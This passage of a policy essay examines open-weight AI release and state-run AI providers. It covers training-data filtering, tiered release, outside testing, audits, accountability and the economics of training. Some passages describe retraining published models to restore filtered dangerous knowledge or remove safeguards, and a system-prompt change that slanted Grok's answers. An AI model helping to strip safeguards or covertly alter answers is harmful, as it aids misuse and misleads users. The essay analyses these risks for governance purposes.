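Open weights also help defenders after release, as they helped Hugging Face's security staff in July. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects alongside GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Nobody knows whether such help outweighs the help to attackers, but it probably depends on how fast the owners of vulnerable software install patches.

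### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer could avoid much of the problem by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker would then have to teach it to the model from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the training documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

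The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject, scoring around chance on the harder form of the test, but matched the unfiltered model on everything else measured. The team then tried to add the missing material by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training.

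These results are impressive for a measure that takes few resources, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the attacker OpenAI imagined could use thousands of times as much computing. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and the models were far weaker than current ones. Filtering also did not stop a model from making good use of a text containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find such a text could read it without a model. That is a fair reply when the person needs a single fact, but it is weaker for a long project.

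OpenAI tried a milder version with less success. It roughly halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model without this filtering. Halving the material may not be enough. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as a whole to mean that filtering works when it removes an entire scientific field and works poorly for narrow topics or for general habits such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can help with hacking, where open models are catching up fastest and where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

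Research in 2026 on filtering training data has mostly been encouraging. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, as earlier work did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford found a larger effect in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights, and that another team saw the same trend up to 5 billion. The largest K2-Horizon model is about 75 times that size, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes studied to apply to it.

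In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering in *DETER*. They work at EPFL, one of the two universities behind Apertus. They trained a model of about 1 billion weights on filtered text and suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. To bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. The researchers suppressed ordinary medical knowledge as a safe substitute for something dangerous, but a clinic would want its model to have that knowledge. Losing useful knowledge like this is the main drawback of the whole approach.

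A developer can reduce that drawback by making two versions of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can cut out. A public builder could publish the reduced version for everyone and host the full one for hospitals and laboratories it has checked. This would suit a builder such as the Apertus team, which already filters its data for legal reasons and would need only one more filter.

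### A tiered release and whether anyone can check it

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers make each model as open as they can show to be safe, instead of choosing between open and closed on principle. Most models would remain free to download. A model that exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and security have been verified, similar to how medical databases such as UK Biobank grant access. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. If no level of access would be safe, the developer would not release the model.

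This approach is more sensible than a general rule for or against open weights, but it works only if someone can tell whether a model meets the conditions. The table shows how much of this a reviewer could determine in 2026.

| Condition for openness | What a reviewer can check | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below a risk threshold | Its scores on tests of biology, hacking and so on | Which score is too high |
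| Its safeguards survive tampering | Whether they withstand the attacks the reviewer tries | Whether they withstand attacks nobody has thought of |
| Only verified people get a restricted model | Names, employers and security arrangements | Whether one of them passes on a copy |
| Society can cope with misuse | Whether a particular defence exists | How much defence is enough |

The most serious gap is the lack of a threshold, which Özcan and colleagues leave to government institutes such as UK AISI to define. Their examples show how hard that will be. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make biological or chemical weapons. A few weeks later DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. The index did not measure the same danger, so it can't be used to judge whether DeepSeek was reckless or Anthropic overcautious.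 In the same year the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both examined AI and biological weapons and agreed that an attacker still needed real expertise. RAND was much more alarmed, partly because it had looked at a different kind of AI system.

Verified access has failed before. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Sandboxes and hosted retraining services avoid this because the weights never leave the provider. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted retraining service, recommends hosted retraining as a stage before publication, though the argument for it doesn't depend on who sells it.

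The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai has a similar scale. Developers release green models freely, release yellow ones in stages or to selected users, and withhold red ones. This framework, too, leaves the thresholds to a "holistic judgment", so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready.

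GLM-5.3 is an example of a tiered release. Z.ai said in August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks, and it gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. He is not independent, since his employer later wrote the framework with Z.ai and he commented on a draft, but his claim is easy to check and seems to be right. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking.

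A two-week delay is better than none, but it is short compared with the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software company to fix a flaw before they publish it. Outsiders also can't tell from a fixed delay which test result would have made Z.ai withhold the weights permanently.

For now, outsiders can check how a developer reviewed its model much more easily than they can check whether the model is safe. They can find out whether the developer tested a version without safeguards, which independent organisations had early access, how long the hosted stage lasted and whether the results are public. A funder could set requirements on all four today, before there is agreement on a safety threshold.

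### Outside testers, and a state that reviews its own model

Defenders of open weights have a good reply to much of this. Anyone can test a published model without asking permission, so more people can look for problems. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed help with attack software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI also found signs that the model was harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, lists three security companies that ran their own tests of the model. One of them, XBOW, thought that if GLM-5.2 had come out six months earlier, it would have been comparable to Anthropic's Mythos.

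According to Thinking Machines, researchers only learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights directly. A closed provider can turn testers away or restrict what they examine.

Outsiders usually get an open-weight model only after its weights are published, when it is too late to stop the release. Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot opened its hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave UK AISI and CAISI eleven days, enough for a preliminary test. If they had found a serious danger, they could have warned Moonshot and the public, but neither institute has authority over a company in Beijing.

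In all these cases the testers worked for someone other than the developer. A state that both runs and reviews a model loses that separation. A minister who has promised a national model by the summer will not welcome a finding in May that it is dangerous. The intelligence services may even want the dangerous ability and prefer to keep it secret. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974 because few people trusted it to do both.

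A company that reviews its own model has the same conflict of interest as a government that does. OpenAI's own advisory group, for example, cleared gpt-oss. A government can check a company's work, but it's less obvious who checks the government's. A separate reviewing body that answers to parliament would help, as would inviting another country's institute to repeat the tests. Legal duties and audits can make such checks compulsory. Publishing the weights would let everyone check the model, but publication couldn't be undone if the state's review was wrong.

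Public funding does not guarantee a safety review. The European Union helped pay for Prelude, OpenEuroLLM's base model. OpenEuroLLM says the model has not been aligned or filtered for safety, has no refusal behaviour, and should not be deployed as a chatbot without more training and safeguards. The announcement reports tests of language and knowledge but none of dangerous abilities. Prelude's standard open source licence does not oblige users to heed the warning.

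Prelude's release was probably harmless. The model has only 9 billion weights, and much stronger models are already free, so it would easily pass a marginal-risk test. Researchers also need base models without refusal training to study what such training does. Even so, a public body that intends to build much stronger models would do well to practise safety reviews now, while mistakes would do little harm.

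### A dangerous ability found a week after launch

A provider launches a frontier-level model on 1 March. On 8 March a university team discovers that the model can break into control software used by hundreds of water utilities, a capability the safety review had missed. The team tells only the provider.

A company that hosts the model and keeps its weights private can block requests about that software the same afternoon. It can then check a week of logs for anyone who has already used the ability, close suspicious accounts and warn the utilities concerned. If the block is easy to get around, the company can withdraw the model while retraining it. Security staff who were using the model to protect water systems lose access in the meantime, and attackers keep anything they learned in the first week.

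A state-run provider can take the same steps, and the government can also order every water utility, through its regulator, to install a repair. But the agency has to admit that its own review failed, and it may be tempted to fix the problem quietly, so the university team would be wise to report the flaw to somebody outside the agency as well.

If the developer published the weights on 1 March, it has far fewer options. At gpt-oss's download rate, people would have downloaded the model about 700,000 times by 8 March. The developer can take down the files, ask Hugging Face and the large hosts to do the same, and publish a corrected version. Many honest users will switch if they hear about it. An attacker will keep the old version, and there are no logs of how the attacker uses it. The developer can't explain the withdrawal straight away, because that would tell attackers what to look for.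 It has to warn the utilities privately and wait for them to repair their software. If that takes six months, attackers have that long to find the flaw themselves.

In a fourth possibility, the developer opens a hosted service on 1 March and plans to publish the weights later. A delay of two weeks, like Z.ai's, or eleven days, like Moonshot's, would have been long enough, because the problem was discovered on day seven. The developer would have had all of a host's options and could also have postponed publication. Neither delay would have been enough for a problem that took a month to surface.

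A longer hosted stage catches more problems, but it puts open-weight users, who already trail by about four months, further behind. Two extra months are a real loss for a programmer who always wants the newest model, but a rural clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own laptop would hardly notice them, since it will probably use the same model for years.

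## Who answers for the model, and to whom

When a safety review misses a dangerous flaw, or a provider quietly changes how its model answers, somebody should have to explain why. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequence can be a fine, a lost job or just bad publicity, and it doesn't have to come from the forum. An audit office usually can't punish an agency, but parliament can act on its report.

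Under this definition, publishing information makes a provider accountable only if a particular forum examines the information and can act on what it finds. Consulting people in advance doesn't make a provider accountable either, because Bovens counts only explanations given after the fact. A citizens' panel that helps write the rules for a public model may improve those rules, but it can't call anyone to account when the model breaks them.

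### Leaving and complaining

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Open-weight release offers exit, because someone who dislikes a new version can keep running the old one, retrain it or switch to another developer's model. A state-run provider offers voice, because people can vote against the government, sue the provider, ask for an audit or request its records.

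Customers who leave a shop put pressure on it because it loses their money. A developer that gives its weights away loses no payment when a user leaves, and it may not notice, since it can't see who is running its model. Being able to leave therefore protects the user but does little to hold the developer accountable. Leaving puts more pressure on a commercial host, which loses a paying customer, and on a developer like Moonshot that also sells hosted access to the model it publishes.

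Customers who leave also don't have to say why. A host that loses a thousand of them knows that something is wrong, but it would need their complaints to learn what. Complaining takes time and some skill, and people who can easily leave often won't bother.

Hirschman's example was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people most likely to complain effectively. Similarly, if a public model got worse, programmers, newspapers and universities could download something better, leaving behind the users with the least money, skill and influence. Hirschman thought a monopoly could sometimes be preferable for this reason. That seems a bad argument for restricting open weights, because people with no alternative would be stuck with poor service until their complaints worked. Departures can also make complaints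 more effective. Hirschman later wrote about East Germany in 1989, where the number of people leaving encouraged those who wanted to stay to protest.

### Whether the public can hold a public provider to account

Sieker and colleagues include public control in their definition of public AI, meaning democratic control with mechanisms for collective decisions and accountability. They say this implies public oversight, funding or production, or a mixture of these. Funding alone is weak evidence of control, since a government can pay for a model without overseeing it. For a state-run provider to be accountable, an official has to be responsible for the model, and citizens have to be able to find out what happened and impose a consequence. The people the model harms also need to be able to complain.

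A public agency usually satisfies the first condition, because a minister or agency head has to answer questions about it. Their answers may be less useful if the agency hosts a model that someone else trained, because they can blame the developer. The condition is harder to meet outside government. Tan and colleagues count universities and non-profits among the institutions accountable to the public, but voters cannot dismiss the heads of either, so any public control has to come through the terms of grants and contracts.

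Finding out what happened is harder. Many countries require public bodies, but not companies, to release records on request, which is a real advantage of public ownership. But the exceptions for national security can be wide. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that government secrecy keeps information about training data, automated decisions and surveillance uses of AI from people who want to sue. This would affect a public chat service mainly if the security services shared its model or its logs, which a government that owned a frontier-level model would have an obvious reason to allow.

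Governments can also take ownership without much explanation. The US Commerce Department converted a grant to the chip maker Intel into a demand for 10% of the company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that there was little or no public debate about such deals and that the commerce secretary made little attempt to justify the Intel one. They support public stakes as a way to give people a say over AI, so they have no reason to exaggerate the problem.

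Elections are a weak way to hold a government accountable for its model, because the same vote also covers taxes, schools and wars. A government could run a biased model for four years and win again because wages rose. Courts can deal with a single decision, but only if someone with a right to sue can show that the provider broke a rule. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of free speech restricts the government but generally leaves companies free to decide what their products say. A citizen refused service because of their opinions might therefore have a constitutional claim against a public provider, but not against OpenAI. However, American courts also let the government choose its own message when it speaks for itself. If a court decided that a public model's answers were government speech, a citizen who thought them biased would have a weak case.

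Some of the people affected have no vote, including resident foreigners, children and users abroad, such as a clinic that depends on a richer country's public service. Users abroad can write to the agency or the press, but if that fails they can only stop using the service.

Voice works best for decisions that many users notice and resent, such as a cut in the daily quota, and worst for changes that nobody sees. A provider can change a model's answers without telling anyone.

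### Government control over answers and questions

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, opposes every form of public ownership, from nationalisation to small equity stakes. Thierer argues that officials would decide which firms, technical approaches and uses of AI deserve support. He expects this to harm competition, speech and freedom, and would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

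The danger to speech is the most serious of these objections for a public chat service. If a government slants the model, the effect is spread over millions of private conversations, each worded differently. Each user sees only their own conversations, whereas everyone can read the same article in a slanted newspaper and object to it.

Thierer's objection has less force against a public option than against nationalisation, because people who distrust a public model can use a private or open-weight one. The risk depends on how many people rely on the public model and whether schools or government offices require it. Private ownership doesn't remove the risk. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression.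 A company that fears losing a licence might change its model's answers before anyone orders it to, though unlike an agency, it can fight an order in court.

Surveillance is a harder problem for accountability than biased answers. People can't complain to a court or vote on the matter if they never learn that an official read their questions to a public chatbot, so the service has to include protection from the start. The provider could delete conversations after a few days, have a separate organisation hold users' names, and require a judge's order for each disclosure. It could also publish the number of orders, so that parliament would notice a sudden rise. Police can demand a private company's logs too, so switching to a commercial host only partly reduces the danger.

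### A new government orders different answers about an election

Suppose four million people use a public chat service. A party wins a close election, its opponents challenge the count in one region, and the case is still before a court. The new minister tells the provider to make the model answer that the result is final and nobody seriously disputes it.

The engineers could change the answers for all four million people within minutes, without retraining the model, by adding one sentence to the system prompt. Chat services normally put this prompt, written instructions that users don't see, in front of each conversation. A private company, xAI, has already had a similar problem. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

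If the public provider also had to publish its system prompt, journalists could find the new sentence the same day, but they would have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. The minister could also avoid the rule by having the provider remove reports about the court case from the sources the model searches, or retrain the model, without changing the prompt. A newspaper or university could detect the change in answers by asking the service the same few hundred questions every day, but it would not learn why they had changed or on whose orders.

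A charter could forbid ministers to give instructions about the model's answers and require the head of the provider to publish any instructions they gave anyway. This works only if the head can refuse without being dismissed, so the charter would need to give the head a fixed term and set narrow grounds for dismissal. An independent board could protect the head, provided its members' terms ended in different years and no single government appointed them all.

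Tan and colleagues cite CERN, the European Research Council and the web standards body W3C as evidence that public institutions can resist capture. But these organisations do research, fund it or set technical standards, and controlling them does little to help a government win elections. Public broadcasters are a closer comparison, and their record of resisting capture is mixed. The BBC's royal charter lasts about ten years, longer than most governments. In Poland, a new parliamentary majority passed a law at the end of 2015 that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' managers and let a minister choose their successors. International observers later found that public television had campaigned for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election. A charter gives little protection against a government with a secure majority if parliament can rewrite it in a week.

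The opposition could also sue, but a court might need months to rule, by which time the dispute over the election would be over.

Published weights would allow a check that the legal safeguards can't provide. If the provider had released the weights it was using before the election, a newspaper could run the old version alongside the new service and print both answers. This works only if the provider publishes every version it puts into service, and most of the four million would probably never look at the comparison.

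With these safeguards, the minister could hardly keep the order secret, and the head of the provider would have good grounds to refuse it. A government that didn't mind the publicity could still get its way by changing the law, but the safeguards would at least give people time to object or leave.

### What outsiders can learn from an open model

A model's weights let outsiders study how it works, but they don't record how its developer chose the data or trained it to behave. If an open-weight model gives slanted answers about an election, a researcher can reproduce the slant and perhaps remove it. The weights won't show whether the slant came from a government order, a lopsided collection of news articles or an accident.

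Fully open models should do better, and Apertus provides a test. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its August evaluation, *Apertus v1.5* (2026), gave the Apertus summary 54% for transparency (a C) and 61% for usefulness (a C+). The sections on public datasets and data processing got full marks. The section on data collected from websites got about 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness, because the team wrote that it used crawlers but gave no further details about how it collected the data.

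This grade for one document is little evidence of how open Apertus is overall. The team has published far more about its data than most developers, and researchers can look through that material for what the summary leaves out. But a website owner who wants to know whether Apertus used their pages is more likely to start with the summary, and will learn very little from it. Such an evaluation is also a weak form of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the Apertus team doesn't have to reply. AIAL can ask questions and publish a bad grade, and it offers to rescore a corrected summary.

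### How much an audit can establish

Answering some questions about a model requires evidence that developers have good reasons to keep confidential, such as security arrangements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine this evidence and publish their conclusions. The paper defines four assurance levels, which differ in how much auditors must take on trust. The costs in the table are the paper's own very uncertain estimates.

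| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; access to several versions through an interface; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to internals; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
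| 3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous access; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

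At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could also confirm that the company followed its own rules before releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, which would exclude Apertus.

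Someone who downloads a model's weights has the kind of access to the model that a level 3 auditor has. But without interviews, decision records or training logs, they can't establish even what a level 2 audit would about the developer. A fully open release adds the training data and code, which help a great deal in answering questions about the model but don't show whether the developer's managers ignored a warning.

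Tan and colleagues argue that public AI could make levels 3 and 4 a "baseline expectation". Governments could make access for auditors a condition of funding, keep old versions of each model, and separate the organisation that runs the computers from the one under examination. These are good ideas, and a legislature could impose them more easily on a public provider than on a private company. But Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that neither level was yet feasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Even with a legal right of access, auditors would still need reliable ways to prove that nobody has run a secret training job.

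The independence rules are awkward for a state as well. At level 3, somebody other than the audited organisation has to pay the auditors. If the ministry that runs the model also pays for the audit, the separation is only formal, so parliament's audit office would be a better client. Parliament would also have to read the report and act on it.

### When many people have changed the model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model. A start-up in Lisbon retrains it to write medical letters and sells the result, a volunteer compresses that version to fit on a laptop, and a software firm builds the compressed copy into a records program. A clinic using the program sends a letter with the wrong dose. The developer can say that it never intended the model for medicine. The start-up can say that its version passed every test, and the volunteer can say that they made no promises on the download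 page. The software firm can say that the clinic should have checked the letter.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reviews research on such chains of firms and notes that they raise questions about responsibility and gaps in regulation. The clinic still owes its patient proper care, so the patient can complain to the clinic, but the clinic is the party least able to work out what went wrong. If the weights of every version were published and are still available, an expert can give each version the same patient record and see where the wrong dose first appears. With a single hosted service, the clinic would have only one organisation to ask, but if the host has since replaced the model, only the host may be able to repeat the test.

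The EU's 2024 product liability directive starts to divide up this responsibility. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes anyone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, but it exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. In the example, the start-up and the software firm would probably be liable, and the volunteer probably would not.

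### Whom the AI laws cover

Laws written for private AI companies may not apply to a public one. For example, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any "person" who has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The Act's definition of a person lists companies, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a state agency seems to fall outside it. The Act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in the state.

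Whether the Act covers a state-owned company is less certain. The list includes corporations, but its closing words suggest that the legislature meant only nongovernmental ones. If the Act did cover such a company, the company's duties would depend on its revenue. Only developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, have to publish a full safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A free public service might have no sales, and the Act doesn't specify whether a government grant counts as revenue. Smaller developers still have to publish basic facts about a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the Act provides for civil penalties only against large developers.

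Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act originally defined large developers by computing power, and that a recent amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The old definition suited public and non-profit developers better, since a free model can be as dangerous as a paid one.

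The Act gives ordinary people little say, even over private companies. Anyone can report an incident, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the public can't obtain the incident reports through a records request. The Act also lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused the harm, which will often be plausible when strangers have modified its weights. A developer that can't see how people use its model may never learn of an incident it would have to report.

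The computing threshold also excludes many open-weight models. Apertus used about a fourteenth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. By the same rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, Moonshot would have needed to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, more than ten times as many as the first Apertus was trained on. Later training also counts towards the total, so Kimi K3 could still have reached the threshold, but it may well fall outside the law even though it is one of the strongest open-weight models.

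The EU's AI Act explicitly counts a public authority as a provider if it develops a model and puts it on the market, even free of charge. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research and AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security, but a public chat service would not qualify for either exemption. The European Commission can fine a model's provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with no revenue can still be fined.

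Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence have fewer duties under the EU AI Act. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model, but they still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when more than 10^25 operations were used in training. Apertus is just below that level, and a larger successor could easily exceed it. Developers whose licences include commercial restrictions, as Kimi K3's does, probably don't qualify for the exemption.

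| Who | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency that trains a model | Apparently outside the Act | Has a provider's duties |
| A company that publishes a model's weights | Has duties above 10^26 operations; faces penalties only above $500 million in revenue | Has a provider's duties, with less paperwork if the licence is open source and the risk is not systemic |
| A host that runs someone else's model | Not a frontier developer, since it trained nothing | Has duties for the chat service, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine |
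| Someone who retrains a published model | Not a frontier developer unless their own training passes 10^26 operations | Usually not a new provider of the model |

The last row leaves the largest gap. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the large Apertus model, that threshold is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Retraining it on 300 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own model when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge, would take less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold. A person could therefore remove a model's safeguards without taking on any of its developer's duties, although they would still be subject to criminal law.

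A legislature that sets up a state-run provider can close the first gap when it writes the founding law. It could require the provider to publish a safety framework and report incidents to an outside body within 72 hours, as New York requires of large companies. It could also give an ombudsman the right to take the provider to court. Fines would be a poor penalty, because they would mostly move money from one public account to another. Holding a public hearing and, if necessary, dismissing whoever made the decision would give officials a better reason to be careful.

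## Paying for training, hosting and replacement

Safety reviews and audits can cost a public provider several million dollars a year, but the model itself costs far more. The developer has to spend a large sum on training before anyone can use the model. Copying the finished weights then costs almost nothing, and running the model costs a little for every answer. Better models appear within a year or two, and the developer has to pay for training again to keep up.

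### Why a price equal to running cost never repays training

Four quantities are enough to show the problem. F is the cost of making the model, including salaries and failed runs. c is the cost of running it for a million tokens, and p is the price the developer charges for them. Q is the number of tokens, in millions, that the developer sells before it has to replace the model. The developer's profit is then:

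profit = (p − c) × Q − F

If the price equals the running cost, p − c is zero and the developer loses F, however many people use the model. To break even, it has to charge p = c + F/Q.

Suppose a model costs $50 million to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and its developer expects to sell 25 trillion tokens. Training adds $2 to the cost of each million tokens, so the developer breaks even at $4. But if it publishes the weights, a rival host can download them for free and charge $2.10. Even if the developer matched that price and kept every customer, it would recover only $2.5 million of its $50 million. If a better model replaces it after half the expected sales, the break-even price rises to $6.

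A developer that keeps its weights private avoids this competition because nobody else can sell the same model. Market prices fit this account. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. The discount is smaller for the most capable models, perhaps because few companies can host an open model that large. Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's.

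Economists have long argued about who should pay F. In 1938 Harold Hotelling proposed that users of bridges and railways should pay only the running cost and that taxes should cover the rest, because a higher price turns away people who would have paid the cost of their own use. Ronald Coase replied in 1946 that if users never pay the full cost, nobody finds out whether they value the bridge enough to justify building it. Similarly, a free public model would reach people who can't afford $4, but a legislature couldn't tell from the model's popularity whether the next one is worth another $50 million.

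### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

Companies publish weights when they expect to earn money from the model in some other way. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports, for example, that Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects people who adapt and run their own models to buy more of its chips and software.

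Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected. By July 2026 Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. Moonshot had too few computers for all the new customers and paused sign-ups, so it also gained from letting other companies' data centres serve some of them. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says that American export controls have kept Chinese laboratories short of chips since 2022. The analyst thinks this shortage makes open weights more attractive to the laboratories but doesn't fully explain their choice.

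Companies that sell applications have another motive because, as Tan and colleagues point out, when inference gets cheaper, more of the profit goes to whoever builds products on top of the models. Meta and similar companies would therefore benefit if governments paid to run open models, and could end up with part of a public hosting subsidy.

These motives can disappear. A famous company with plenty of chips gains less from giving a model away, and its investors can see other hosts earning money from a model they paid for. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. The company said it was worried about misuse. Björkegren notes that the secrecy began at about the time the models became economically useful, and both explanations may be right.

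Some developers now publish the weights but seek payment from commercial hosts. Kimi K3's licence, quoted by Willison, requires a separate agreement with Moonshot for any business that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to receive a share of the hosts' revenue. Tan and colleagues suggest a similar model for AI in general, based on the light dues that ship owners paid to finance lighthouses. They add that it matters who collects the dues; under the K3 licence, a private company collects the payments.

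A host that owes the developer part of its revenue has less room to undercut the developer's prices, so some money can go towards F. But the contract also creates a legal risk, because, as Interconnected argues, earning revenue exposes a developer to regulation. A host that only downloads a file can argue that it has received information, which American sanctions law may exempt. A host with a contract is clearly doing business with Moonshot, and the US government could forbid that by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

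| Company | What it publishes | How it hopes to earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Sales of chips and software |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Hosted access and agreements with large hosts |
| Alibaba | Qwen models | Cloud services and, reportedly, a share of large users' revenue |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Its own products, a stronger closed model and licences for large companies |

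### Meta's return to open weights and the end of free Qwen Code

Tan and colleagues cite Meta and Alibaba to show that private companies can withdraw access whenever they like, but by December 2026 both examples looked more complicated.

Meta came to open weights partly by accident. When somebody leaked the first Llama in March 2023, the company tried to stop the copies from spreading, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. In 2024 it reported nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models. It later moved to a new model family, Muse, and kept the first Muse models closed, consistent with reports that Llama 4 would be the last Llama.

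Meta changed course again in August 2026, when it said that it would publish weights and launch a model called Muse Glimmer, according to *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026). On 15 October it published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active for any one token. It fits on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them.

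Meta has released the weights of Muse Spark with conditions, reversing its earlier closed course (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the conditions: products must display "Built with Muse", companies with more than $20 million a month in revenue need a separate licence, and all users must follow Meta's acceptable use rules. The same terms cover models that people derive from Muse and the text it generates. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

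Meta also wants to keep its best model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. It had announced that model a few days earlier. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3. If so, Meta gave away an older model once it had better ones to sell. Reports that Meta was abandoning open weights were wrong, or at least premature. But Tan and colleagues were right that users depend on decisions they have no part in, and Meta could reverse its policy a third time.

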